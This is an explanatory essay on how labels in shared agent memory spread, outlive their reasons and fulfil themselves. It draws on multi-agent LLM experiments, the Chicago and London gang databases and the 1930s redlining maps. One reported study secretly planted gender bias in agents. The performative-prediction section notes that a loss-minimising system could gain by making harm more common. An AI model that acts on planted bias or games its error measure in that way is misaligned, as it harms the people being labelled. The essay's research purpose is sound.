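The team tested eight policies on four model families (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5), with 100 set-ups for each family. Two policies served as limits: one shared nothing and the other shared everything. The vote admitted a claim if a cited source supported it and nothing in view contradicted it. Another policy had a language model judge each claim. The source-type rule admitted fresh claims from authoritative sources, such as official registers, unless something contradicted them. The other three looked for copies and either required separate sources or sent suspicious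 agreement for review. The table gives the range across the four families.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers from the reader | True answers, where a true value existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language-model judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
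| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Three copy-detecting rules | 12–33% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |

The copy-detecting rules kept out most false claims, but they rejected an even larger share of the true ones. In the 60 basic set-ups for each family, they admitted no claims, true or false, although some of those set-ups gave a second agent separate confirmation. A fleet with such a rule would ignore copies of Robot 7's entry, but also a real danger that only one robot had seen.

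These rules rejected every false claim that came with a word-for-word copy, but when the copy was reworded, they accepted the false claim in 72% to 78% of set-ups. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter detector, which used a language model to check whether two sentences implied each other, and it let through 10%. An ideal detector, given the true origin of every document, let through none.

But when two independent sources stated the same claim, even the ideal detector accepted it in 95% of set-ups if it was false and 90% if it was true. Knowing where every claim came from would therefore prevent double counting, though it would not show which claims are true. The source-type rule resisted reworded copies marked as web text, but when the same kind of copy was marked as coming from an official register, the reader gave the false answer 70% of the time.

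### What the reader did with a false claim

In the 553 tests where the store held one false claim and no true one, the reader repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model family. The instructions told the reader to use the shared beliefs "and nothing else", so the rate reflects how closely it followed instructions as much as how readily it accepted false claims. The result is still relevant to a fleet whose planning software has no information except a label.

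A true claim in the store helped a lot. With one false claim and one true claim, the reader gave only the false value in 15% of 160 tests and named both values in another 29%. Results varied widely by model, with Qwen3.5-9B mentioning the false value in 60% of its tests and Claude Opus 5 in 16%.

The protection may weaken as false entries accumulate. When a single true claim appeared beside three or more false entries, the reader gave only the false value in 42% of tests, but there were only 24 such tests. This didn't happen in any of the eight tests with two false entries. All this evidence comes from scenarios like the county board, in which an official record confirmed the truth. Policies could dispute or replace entries in the store, but none of the tested policies did so, and all 1,695 false entries stayed in place.

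### When agents stopped reading the store

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fill shared memory with falsehoods by reading and repeating one another. They prevented agents from reading the memory but still let the final reader read it. They used the policy that shares everything, with 60 set-ups each for Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

| Measure | Claude, store readable | Claude, store hidden | Qwen, store readable | Qwen, store hidden |
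|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per set-up | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Claims that declared a shared belief as their basis | 189 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False entries in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False answers from the reader | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

For Claude, hiding the store cut the agents' proposals by about three-quarters but removed only one false entry. The falsehoods had come from the documents. Reading the store led agents to agree with these falsehoods more often but created almost no new ones.

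Results for Llama-3.1-8B, which was not part of this test, are consistent with this. Under the policy that shares everything, Llama's agents proposed 735 false claims in 100 set-ups, compared with 62 for Qwen, but nearly the same share of stores ended up with a false claim (63% for Llama and 62% for Qwen). When the team replaced the store with Mem0, a published memory system that merges duplicates, it merged 86% of Llama's entries, but the share of stores with a false claim fell only to 60%.

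The result is strong evidence against the simple account in this setting, but it leaves two routes to harm untested. First, a policy that admits everything cannot admit more when agents agree, and Li and colleagues say they do not know whether the extra agreement would get false claims past a policy that counts support. Second, the agents received a fixed schedule of documents, so a false entry could not change what they observed later. In a delivery fleet, a false entry can change later observations because the robots stop visiting B.

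If a fleet's planner avoids B after one bad entry, Robot 7's original entry is enough to cause the harm, and the copies add little. Copies matter more when software or staff require several reports before acting or weigh a correction against the number of entries it contradicts.

### Bias in groups of agents

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents that communicate become more biased about people than agents that work alone. They gave groups of four agents multiple-choice questions in which two answers expressed stereotypes and the correct answer was "unknown". The agents answered separately, then read one another's answers and reasons over several rounds. A conversation counted as free of stereotypes only if no agent ended with a stereotyped answer.

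When agents had conflicting group identities, a single GPT-4.1-mini agent passed the BBQ stereotype test 86% of the time, compared with 84% for cooperating groups, 78% for debating groups, and 27% for competing groups. Without group identities, single agents and cooperating groups both scored 93%.

However, a group of four has four chances to fail. If each agent avoided stereotypes 86% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would avoid them only about 56% of the time. The small fall in cooperating groups is therefore not evidence that bias spread. The competing groups did much worse than 56%, so competition clearly did harm.

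Following the same agents through a conversation gives better evidence of spread. The number of stereotyped answers more than doubled in cooperating and debating groups with one OpenAI model, and more than tripled in competing groups with Qwen 2.5 7B. Bias appeared and spread fastest in the first exchange. Nguyen and colleagues also varied which agents could read each other in groups of five. When every agent could read every other, 71% of Llama 3.1 70B's conversations were free of stereotypes, compared with 84% when the agents formed a chain. The gap for GPT-4o-mini was smaller, at 82% versus 87%.

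These models acquired their stereotypes in training. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups developed a preference that their members lacked individually. In each game, two agents from a population of 24 each named a letter and earned points if the letters matched. Each agent remembered its last five games. With no history and a choice between Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By an agent's third game, the share choosing M was 56.3%, and the populations favoured M as their shared letter.

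The preference came from how the model interpreted mixed histories. An agent that had failed first with M against Q, and then with Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same failures in the opposite order chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents without a history would not have shown this. But the letters had no meaning and the agents earned points for agreeing, so following others was sensible and no agent held a false belief. Ashery and colleagues leave norms about race and gender to future work.

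*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) studied a setup closer to a shared record of performance. Numbered agents, all running the same model, did jobs at which each had an 80% chance of success. At first the program assigned the jobs at random. In some runs, a "boss" agent then assigned them after reading the whole history. Across many runs, no agent was consistently associated with any job, but within a run the agents came to see one another as suited to particular kinds of work.

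An index of this sorting averaged about 0.7 with random assignment and 0.9 under a boss. With four job categories, the index would be 0.35 if an agent's associations were spread evenly and 1.39 if they all fell into one category. Some sorting would appear by chance, because agents get uneven job histories in a short run, so comparing the two conditions is more informative than either score alone. Guo and Xu also had a language model look for stereotypes in the logs. It found them in 98% to 100% of cases with or without a boss, so that measure could not distinguish the conditions.

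A group can also suppress bias. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents predict which students would fail a mathematics course, and secretly instructed some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. They measured the effect by adding the fall in predicted failures for the favoured gender to the rise for the other. Planting the bias let them compare one biased agent with several, although the bias did not arise naturally.

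In a simple pipeline, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made the predictions. A longer pipeline added a conventional statistical predictor. If the predictor and the language model agreed on pass or fail, the system used the predictor's probability. If they disagreed, a judge agent decided. The longer pipeline cut the average effect by 74% when only the predicting agent favoured women, but much of this protection disappeared when all the agents, including the judge, shared the bias. Gemini 3's effect was then 37 percentage points, nearly double the sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone (19 points).

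Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that groups amplify bias by more than the sum of the separate effects. Their figures for this test support that for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, but the joint effect was smaller than the sum for the other three models. In the simple pipeline, even Gemini 3's joint effect of 50 points was below the sum of 70. Whether a group amplifies or suppresses bias seems to depend on the model, how the agents are connected, and whether any agent has a separate basis for judgement.

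These experiments used fictional documents, letters of the alphabet, test questions, invented jobs and student records. None tested labels on real neighbourhoods, and no agent decided which district to observe next. The experiments show what can happen when agents share claims, but not how often a fleet would mislabel a place.

### When pooling helps

The case for pooling is that many observers have more data than one, and some can correct the others. If each robot's report is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with five independent reports and 99.7% with 25. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues states the general result that when people can see one another's evidence as well as their choices, a large enough group's belief comes arbitrarily close to the truth. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a single true entry sharply reduced false answers, a correction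 that an agent with only the false document could not have made alone.

The benefit depends on how far the observers' errors coincide. If *n* reports are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent reports. Twenty robots with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about seven independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two. Adding more robots cannot raise the figure above 1/ρ, so a thousand robots with a correlation of 0.5 would still be worth only two. Robots that run the same model, as the agents in most of these experiments did, may have highly correlated errors even if they never read one another's entries.

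Pooling also works only if each report is right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right only 15% of the time, so sharing reduces accuracy. New evidence also has to keep reaching the store, and avoidance and duplicate filters like MemClaw's can prevent that.

Updating in rounds, which reduced the effect of luck in the urn model, can also help against cascades. Banerjee found that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested in 1992 that a group may do better if the first several people all choose before any of their choices are revealed.

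Separate diners have little reason to accept such a rule once they know their place in the order. The second diner would have to pick the restaurant that looks slightly worse to her so that strangers after her could learn from her choice. Banerjee calls the harm she does to others by following the crowd a "herd externality". A company that owns all the robots would bear that harm itself, so it has another reason to make test visits to B.

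## Why labels outlast the reasons for them

A test visit shows what district B is like that day. Suppose a gang robs delivery robots in B all spring, and Robot 7 correctly records "District B: high theft risk". In June the police arrest the gang, and B becomes as safe as A. By July the label is wrong, even though more evidence in spring would have confirmed it.

How quickly such a label loses its value depends on how long dangers last. If the danger in a labelled district has a 10% chance of ending each month and never returns, the label has a 53% chance of still being right after six months, 28% after a year and 8% after two years, even though the stored line stays the same.

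Sharing full counts helps a fleet avoid false labels, but it helps less with outdated ones. Suppose the robots had ten incidents in 100 visits to B in spring, a rate of 10%, and the true rate then fell to 2%. If the software gives old and new visits equal weight, the fleet needs another 700 visits to bring B's recorded rate down to 3%, which could take years if it avoids B.

### Adding a label and removing it

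One robot can add a label after one visit, but to remove it, a person or program must check whether the danger has passed and have the authority and access to delete every copy. Often nobody checks, because deliveries still arrive by other routes. Some of this difficulty is useful, because a fleet that let any robot delete a warning after one trip without incident would soon lose its accurate warnings too.

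Labels that last because they were copied are harder to justify. The label on B may survive in a robot's own files, a weekly summary or a partner company's database. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can persist in data that software derived from it. In the research they surveyed, the rarest capability was rollback, which means undoing an entry and whatever followed from it. Suppose there are 18 copies and a deletion has an independent 95% chance of reaching each one. The chance that it reaches them all is about 40%, and a surviving copy can spread again if another agent mistakes it for a new report.

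### Six memories and two lookups

Even when a correction exists, an agent has to look for it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language-model agents look. Each agent worked for an invented software company and inherited six one-line memories from its predecessors. According to one memory, a discount had brought in 31% more new accounts but lowered renewals by 12 points, and the company should not repeat the discount.

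On day 76 the agent could request the original records behind two of the six memories, and it chose a provisional plan from five options. On day 79 a competitor cut its prices for the second time, which made the discount tempting. The agent then made its final decision. In half of the episodes, a corrected measurement had cancelled the warning on day 68, but nobody had updated the memory. The archive returned the old and new records together, so a single lookup would reveal the change. An agent that missed it would refuse a discount the company no longer had reason to avoid, much as a fleet might avoid B after the gang's arrest.

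In the first run, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the warning in 20% of episodes, compared with the 33% expected from picking two of the six memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text and left the good news in place, the agents looked up the same memory 67% of the time.

When the warning was out of date, the agents still followed it in their final decisions in 77% of 150 episodes. A repeat with new wording and a second scenario about suppliers each gave 75%. The agents accepted the correction when they saw it. In the first run, all 32 agents that had looked up the outdated warning then chose the discount, compared with two of the 118 that had not looked it up.

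Nakayashiki then used one of the agent's two lookups to fetch the record behind the warning. This cut the share of decisions that followed the outdated memory from 77% to 3%. In a later run, fetching a different record made little difference. In ten other models, fetching the record behind the warning cut the share from 63% to 1%. The method shows how much a well-chosen lookup can achieve, but it relies on the experimenter knowing which memory is out of date.

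The agents were not necessarily wrong to skip checking the warning. If 5% of the warnings in a store were out of date, then at the first run's error rates agents would decide wrongly 4.5% of the time when they chose their own lookups and 0.2% when they always checked the warning. Always checking is worthwhile only if the lookup it displaces would have prevented fewer errors than that difference. Nakayashiki did not measure how often warnings go out of date in working systems. Leaving warnings out of memory would also do harm, since agents repeated the discount in 21% of episodes when the prohibition was still valid but the memory omitted it.

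With more lookups, agents did reach the warning.

| Lookups allowed | Episodes in which the agent looked up the warning | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

The agents therefore gave the warning a low priority but did not avoid it altogether. In a store with thousands of entries and a few lookups per task, agents might never check a low-priority entry.

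Nakayashiki found earlier that agents spend their lookups on memories that support the plan they already have. That fits these results, since no agent with an outdated warning was planning a discount on day 76. But the timing also made the task harder than it has to be in practice, because the agents had to choose their lookups three days before the competitor's price cut and could not make more afterwards. A delivery robot, by contrast, could check the label on B when an order from B arrives.

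### A rule that redirected the lookups

In another experiment, three of the six memories stated a limit or prohibition, and one of those three was out of date. Nakayashiki added a sentence to the instructions telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options before them, without identifying the outdated memory. With two lookups, the number of decisions that followed the outdated memory fell from 134 out of 150 to none.

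The rule helped agents find prohibitions more than it helped them tell which one had expired. With a single lookup, agents following the rule reached the outdated memory 44% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three prohibitions. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. With two lookups, agents nearly always picked the same pair, which happened to include the outdated one.

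Marking each memory with the date of its latest source record did not make agents more likely to check the warning that had changed, and neither did telling them to prefer the oldest memories. A company that adds a "last updated" field to its risk labels therefore can't assume that its agents will use it to decide what to check.

The outdated warning in these tests always concerned the tempting option, so a rule that favoured relevant prohibitions was likely to find it. A fleet's store may hold hundreds of risk labels, and because they all state a limit, the rule would help little in choosing among those that affect the same route. The scenarios were also artificial business decisions, and one person wrote them and ran every replication.

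The supplier scenario is the closest to the gang in B. Its warning about a vendor's late deliveries was right when written, but two later quarters of delivery data replaced it. The first version of the scenario mistakenly gave the agents a three-day deadline, a good reason to refuse a vendor that needed six weeks to start. After Nakayashiki corrected this, agents followed the outdated warning in 76% of episodes with their own lookups and 3% with the chosen lookup. One of the six models, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the vendor's record every time, so the chosen lookup did not improve its results.

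### Habits that outlive the evaluator

Memory can also preserve a way of working after the incentive for it is gone. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent write four answers to each open question. An evaluator that favoured long answers chose one of the four for the memory store. A second agent, whose evaluator had no such preference, then read the store and answered new questions. Liu compared its scores with those of an agent that read an unbiased store.

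With an older model, DeepSeek V4-Chat, the gap in scores was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10) when the store kept the chosen answers intact, and 2.03 when a language model condensed them first. The gap was zero in three runs with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in the only run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. One exploratory run had suggested a large effect, but Liu could not reproduce it.

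An exact zero is surprising for free-form answers, since two different stores would normally produce at least slightly different wording. The newer models may have ignored the stored examples, in which case they would not have benefited from good ones either. The test was also small, with only six questions for the second agent. It gives little reason to expect current models to resist outdated risk labels, because a label is a claim about the world, while a long answer is only an example of style. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that followed Nakayashiki's outdated warnings.

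### Chicago's gang records

Police lists show what happens to shared labels over many years. In Chicago, officers labelled people as gang members, and the public called these records the "gang database". The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) found that the department had spread the information across at least 18 forms, databases and mapping tools, with no single database. According to The Chicago Reporter, even department officials were unsure of all the places that held it.

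One of the largest collections of gang records consisted of cards on which Chicago police recorded gang membership at arrest. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021) reported that the cards covered 134,242 people, 95% of them Black or Latino. Thirteen of the city's 77 community areas accounted for over half of the cards. Because officers made these entries during arrests, people in heavily policed areas had more chances to get the label.

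A person could be given an entry for admitting to belonging to a gang, for wearing or using its emblems, tattoos or hand signals, or for being identified by an officer with "special intelligence" on gangs, according to The Daily Line (2019). But 12% of the people had no reason recorded and 11% had no gang named, according to the Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability's *Meeting Minutes* (2023). Recorded ages ranged from zero to 117. Anyone who read one of the roughly 16,000 entries without a reason had no original observation to check.

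More than 500 outside agencies could read the information, and no agreements governed how they used it, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections*. The county sheriff's office searched it most, and the public schools came third. Immigration agencies searched it at least 32,000 times between 2009 and 2018. WTTW News' *Illinois State Police Keeps Data on Suspected Gang Members. ICE Has Access* described a man immigration officials detained for ten months because of a false gang label.

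The police did not tell people they were on the list, offered no appeal, did not routinely review or purge old entries, and had no internal procedure for correcting wrong ones. Members of the department told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that gang designations often become inaccurate as soon as an officer records them.

Without removals, a list fills with outdated names even if every entry was accurate at first. Suppose a police force correctly labels the same number of gang members every year for 20 years, and a quarter of those still in gangs leave each year. At the end, only about 20% of the names belong to current members. Nobody knows the real figure for Chicago, and some entries were false from the start. Anthony Driver, president of the city's police oversight commission, said his father was listed despite never having had anything to do with gangs.

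The police defended the records as vital to their work against gang violence. In 2019 they promised a new system, but according to ProPublica they would not agree to erase all the old records. Two years later they had made little progress on the new system, and officers still relied on the old data. A July 2020 draft of the rules also made it easier to add people, by dropping a restriction under which district officers could enter a name only while completing an arrest report.

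In September 2023 the oversight commission voted 5–0 to bring all gang-data practices under formal police policy and to require its own approval for any new one. WTTW News describes the database as discontinued that year. Neither change in the commission's minutes orders old records erased, and copies may remain elsewhere. Illinois runs a statewide gang file that immigration agencies can read, and the Chicago police did not answer WTTW's questions about whether that file still holds names the department had entered. The state file's manual rejects the idea of "once a gang member, always a gang member" and requires deletion five years after entry. A name that Chicago added in 2023 could therefore stay there until 2028.

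### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's police had a smaller list and a system for rating risk, yet outdated labels persisted there too. They built the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify the most harmful gang members in each borough, according to the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) by MOPAC, the London Mayor's policing office. BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* says it was also meant to cover people at risk of becoming victims. Police rated each person red, amber or green based on arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media posts. Black people made up 78% of those listed, according to IT Pro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix*.

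The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, began investigating the list in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* explains that the list had a valid purpose but the police used it unlawfully. They did not properly distinguish victims from offenders and shared the data more widely than necessary. A housing association or employer who learned that someone was on the list might not know whether that person was a victim or an offender.

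The ICO also found that the police kept monitoring people after intelligence showed they were no longer active in gangs, Local Government Lawyer reported. The police should have removed the label once they had that intelligence.

Copies kept other labels in use. Each of London's 32 boroughs ran its own version of the Matrix and sent data to a central database, according to UKAuthority. Verdict reported that some boroughs continued to monitor people after their removal from the Matrix. In November 2018 the ICO gave the police six months to reform the system, which included erasing informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria. The police told The Independent that they had already stopped sharing the list with organisations that had no individual agreement.

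London's police, unlike Chicago's, then removed many names from their list. It shrank from 3,881 people in August 2017 to 1,933 by the second annual review, according to Mayor of London figures. Those removed included nearly 490 people in the green band, some of whom had a harm score of zero.

Someone who stays out of trouble for a year while on a watch list may have left crime behind or may be holding back because the police are watching. London's analysis therefore also covered the period after removal. Most of those removed had very low rates of offending and victimisation in the year before and the year after, according to the Mayor of London. This is good evidence that the police could safely drop these labels, but not that they could have dropped the rest, since they had removed mainly the people with the lowest risk.

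The Mayor's 2018 review also credited the Matrix with reducing violence among the people on it. OnLondon's *Metropolitan Police recommended to 'comprehensively overhaul' its Gangs Matrix database* reported that the same review found young Black men over-represented relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims. A list can therefore prevent some violence and still include many people who should not be on it. The police eventually discontinued the Matrix.

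### How closely a fleet resembles the police lists

A robot that keeps its own copy of the label "District B: high theft risk" after the company withdraws it is like a London borough that keeps an informal list. The Chicago entries that list no reason resemble labels with no record of their source.

Nakayashiki's agents had an advantage over anyone who read those Chicago entries, because they could find an accurate correction with one lookup. Chicago did not routinely produce corrections, so a more careful reader would often have found none. A rule that agents check their warnings is useful only if someone keeps the underlying records up to date, and a fleet that avoids B will have no new records.

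A delivery company should be able to delete labels more easily than a city can, because it can order every robot to drop them. Chicago had shared its records with hundreds of agencies it did not control. Companies lose this advantage if they sell their labels to insurers or exchange them with one another.

Outside pressure played a large part in ending both police lists. Campaigners complained, and an inspector general in Chicago and a regulator in London had the power to examine the records. Residents of district B may never learn that a delivery fleet avoids them. Even if they do, a label on their district may be harder to challenge than a named person's entry in a police file.

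Institutions may also keep labels because wrongly removing one is riskier for the person deciding than wrongly keeping one. An officer who removes a name can expect blame if that person later shoots someone, but faces no penalty for leaving an unnecessary name on the list. Routing software will also favour keeping labels if its designers penalise it for every robbed robot but not for the orders it refuses.

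## When a label changes what it describes

The gang's arrest made a true label on district B false. A false label can also become true because people act on it. Suppose B is as safe as A when Robot 7's entry reaches the rest of the fleet. The robots stop collecting meals there after dark, and two restaurants lose that business and start closing at eight. By nine the street is empty, so nobody is around to see a thief. If incidents then rise from 2% of visits to 5%, B has become more dangerous. This differs from lock-in, where B stays safe and nobody finds out, and from the urn model, where patrols changed the records without changing the crime.

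### The self-fulfilling prophecy

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a fictional bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because so many of them believed the rumour. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to new behaviour which makes the belief come true. A forecast of Halley's comet can't fulfil itself in this way, because it has no effect on the comet's orbit. A pothole label can't either, because cars that steer round a pothole don't deepen it.

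Merton's main concern was race in the United States. White trade unionists excluded Black workers, saying that Black workers broke strikes and accepted low pay. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and shut out of the unions took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. Union members then pointed to the strikebreaking as proof of their claim. Merton called this a "reign of error", because believers can cite real events to support their belief.

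His evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking was that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers. This is the right kind of comparison because it includes cases where the treatment changed. It isn't conclusive, because the unions that admitted Black workers may already have differed from the others.

### Identical workers, different expectations

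Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed how a belief about a group can be self-confirming even when the groups start out identical and employers reason correctly. In their model, workers decide whether to train for a better job before they meet an employer. The employer sees a worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker has trained.

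The following figures illustrate their simplest case, with two groups called easterners and westerners. A trained worker passes the test 40% of the time, an untrained worker fails it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly from nothing to $10,000 across workers in each group. An employer gains $1,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses $3,000 by promoting an untrained one, so after an unclear result it promotes only if the worker is at least 75% likely to have trained.

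- **Westerners.** Employers believe that 80% have trained. After an unclear result, a westerner is 92% likely to have trained, so employers promote. A trained westerner always gets the job and an untrained one gets it 20% of the time. Training is therefore worth $8,000, and the 80% of westerners whose costs are lower than that train.
- **Easterners.** Employers believe that 40% have trained. After an unclear result, the probability is only 67%, so employers refuse. A trained easterner gets the job 40% of the time and an untrained one never does. Training is worth $4,000, and 40% train.

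Both beliefs are correct. An employer who audited 10,000 easterners would find that about 4,000 had trained, and might attribute the difference to the easterners themselves. The low expectation also costs employers money, since they earn an average of $160 per easterner, compared with $680 per westerner.

One employer cannot break this loop alone. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer will consider them, so a single generous firm hardly changes what training is worth to them. But Coate and Loury note that an employer whose own workers respond to its promotion policy could test its beliefs by trying different standards.

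A law that requires equal promotion rates can remove the difference or make it worse. If easterners are less than about 19% of the workforce in this example, the cheapest way for employers to comply is to promote easterners who fail the test. Employers end up promoting three-quarters of them, so easterners gain little from training and only 20% train, half as many as before. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, tried a different policy in laboratory job markets, paying firms to hire workers from the group they had been rejecting. The subsidies almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but few of the benefits lasted after the payments ended.

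### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical account of "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let *D*(θ) be the pattern of data that the world produces once people act on that model. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an observation *Z*. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

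θₛ = arg min_θ E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ).

In words, no other model would fit the data that θₛ itself brought about any better. Retraining on those data returns the same model.

Suppose a company publishes one number for B, its estimate of the share of visits that end in an incident, and people respond so that

true rate = 2% + 0.6 × published estimate.

The company first measures the rate before it has published anything, gets 2%, and then re-estimates perfectly each year.

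| Year | Published estimate | True rate that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 4.97% | 4.98% |
| Long run | 5% | 5% |

The stable estimate is 2% / (1 − 0.6) = 5%. At that point the label is calibrated: incidents occur exactly as often as it predicts. The risk is also two and a half times what it would have been without a published estimate.

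The starting figure makes no difference in the long run. If the company begins with a false estimate of 10%, the true rate is 8% in the first year, 6.8% in the second and 6.1% in the third. It would again settle at 5%, though the company would seem to be steadily correcting an exaggeration. The stable rate does depend on the strength of the response. If the multiplier were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the stable rate would be 2.9%, and if it were 0.9, it would be 20%.

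Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not respond too sharply to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows stability for a wider range of problems, using algorithms that learn as they go and do nearly as well as the best fixed rule in hindsight. A fleet could therefore arrive at a figure like 5% through ordinary learning, without anyone choosing it.

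A stable model need not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the smallest average loss on the data it produces. Under squared error, the optimal estimate for B is 0%. The true rate would then be 2%, so the estimate is slightly too low. Its average squared error is still only 0.020, compared with 0.0475 at the stable point, because rare incidents are easier to predict.

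In this case the safest district also gives the lowest error, but that isn't always so. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a biased coin whose odds shift towards the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 60% of the time without a prediction, and each percentage point the prediction is above 50% adds 0.3 points to that chance. The stable prediction is 64%, which matches the true chance that results from it. The optimal prediction, which has the lowest error, is 75%, and it raises the true chance to 67.5%. If heads stood for a robbery, a system rewarded only for low error would gain by making robbery more common.

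The example also shows one advantage of a shared store. Suppose 20 companies contribute equally to the effect on B, and all publish 5%. If one withdraws its estimate, the rate falls only to 4.85%, and then to about 4.7% as the others re-estimate. That company would probably conclude that labels have little effect. If all 20 use one shared store and its owner withdraws the label, the rate falls to 2%.

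### The federal lending maps of the 1930s

The best-known test of shared labels on real places concerns the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a US federal agency that refinanced troubled mortgages during the Great Depression. Between 1935 and 1940 it mapped 239 cities with the help of local estate agents and lenders, grading neighbourhoods from A (green, the least risky for lenders) through B (blue) and C (yellow) to D (red). Race explicitly affected the grades. A surveyor in Tacoma, Washington, wrote that a red area might have been yellow without its Black and poor foreign-born residents.

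The fear was that lenders would refuse mortgages in areas with low grades. Fewer people could then buy there, prices would fall, and owners would have less reason to pay for repairs, so the areas would become the poor risks that their grades implied. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, concluded that the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents, and increased racial segregation.

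Aaronson and colleagues mainly compared quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of the boundaries in 149 cities. In 1930 the Black share of residents was already about six percentage points higher on the D side of boundaries between C and D areas, and the gap had been growing since 1910, so a simple comparison of the two sides would be misleading. They therefore drew grid lines through areas where HOLC had put no boundary, and gave the most weight to lines with similar gaps and trends before the maps. The gap along these comparison lines disappeared by about 1960. The gap along the real boundaries grew to 11 points by 1970, then fell to about three by 2010.

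They also looked at boundaries that were unlikely under their statistical model and that HOLC may have drawn merely to close a shape on the map. From 1910 to 1930, the Black share of the population was almost the same on both sides of these boundaries. By 1970 it was nine percentage points higher on the D side.

House values followed a similar course. They were about 16% lower on the D side in 1930, 27% lower in 1980 and 3% lower in 2010. The damage extended beyond red areas. Along the borders between B and C areas, where almost no Black people had lived before the maps, the Black share of the population was more than eight percentage points higher on the C side by 1970, and houses there were still worth 7.5% less in 2010.

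A separate test used HOLC's rule of mapping only cities with at least 40,000 people. Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above this size with 26 unmapped cities just below it. In 1930, home ownership was 48% in the mapped cities and 46% in the unmapped ones. By 1980 the figures were 55% and 58%, a relative loss of five percentage points for the mapped cities. A comparison around a false cutoff of 25,000 people showed no similar decline.

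Even on these estimates, the maps account for only 15% to 30% of the gaps in home ownership and Black share between whole C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the gap in house values.

### Who used the maps

Maps from the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) could have changed lending only if someone consulted them. Hillier (2003) objected in *Redlining and the Home Owners' Loan Corporation* that earlier researchers had offered no specific evidence that lenders used the maps to decide where to lend. HOLC restricted access to the maps and, according to an archive guide, never gave them to private interests. One Chicago estate agent wrote to an HOLC official hoping to "borrow" a map "when you are not looking". Hillier takes the letter as evidence that HOLC kept its maps confidential, while Aaronson and colleagues cite it as a sign that some lenders saw them.

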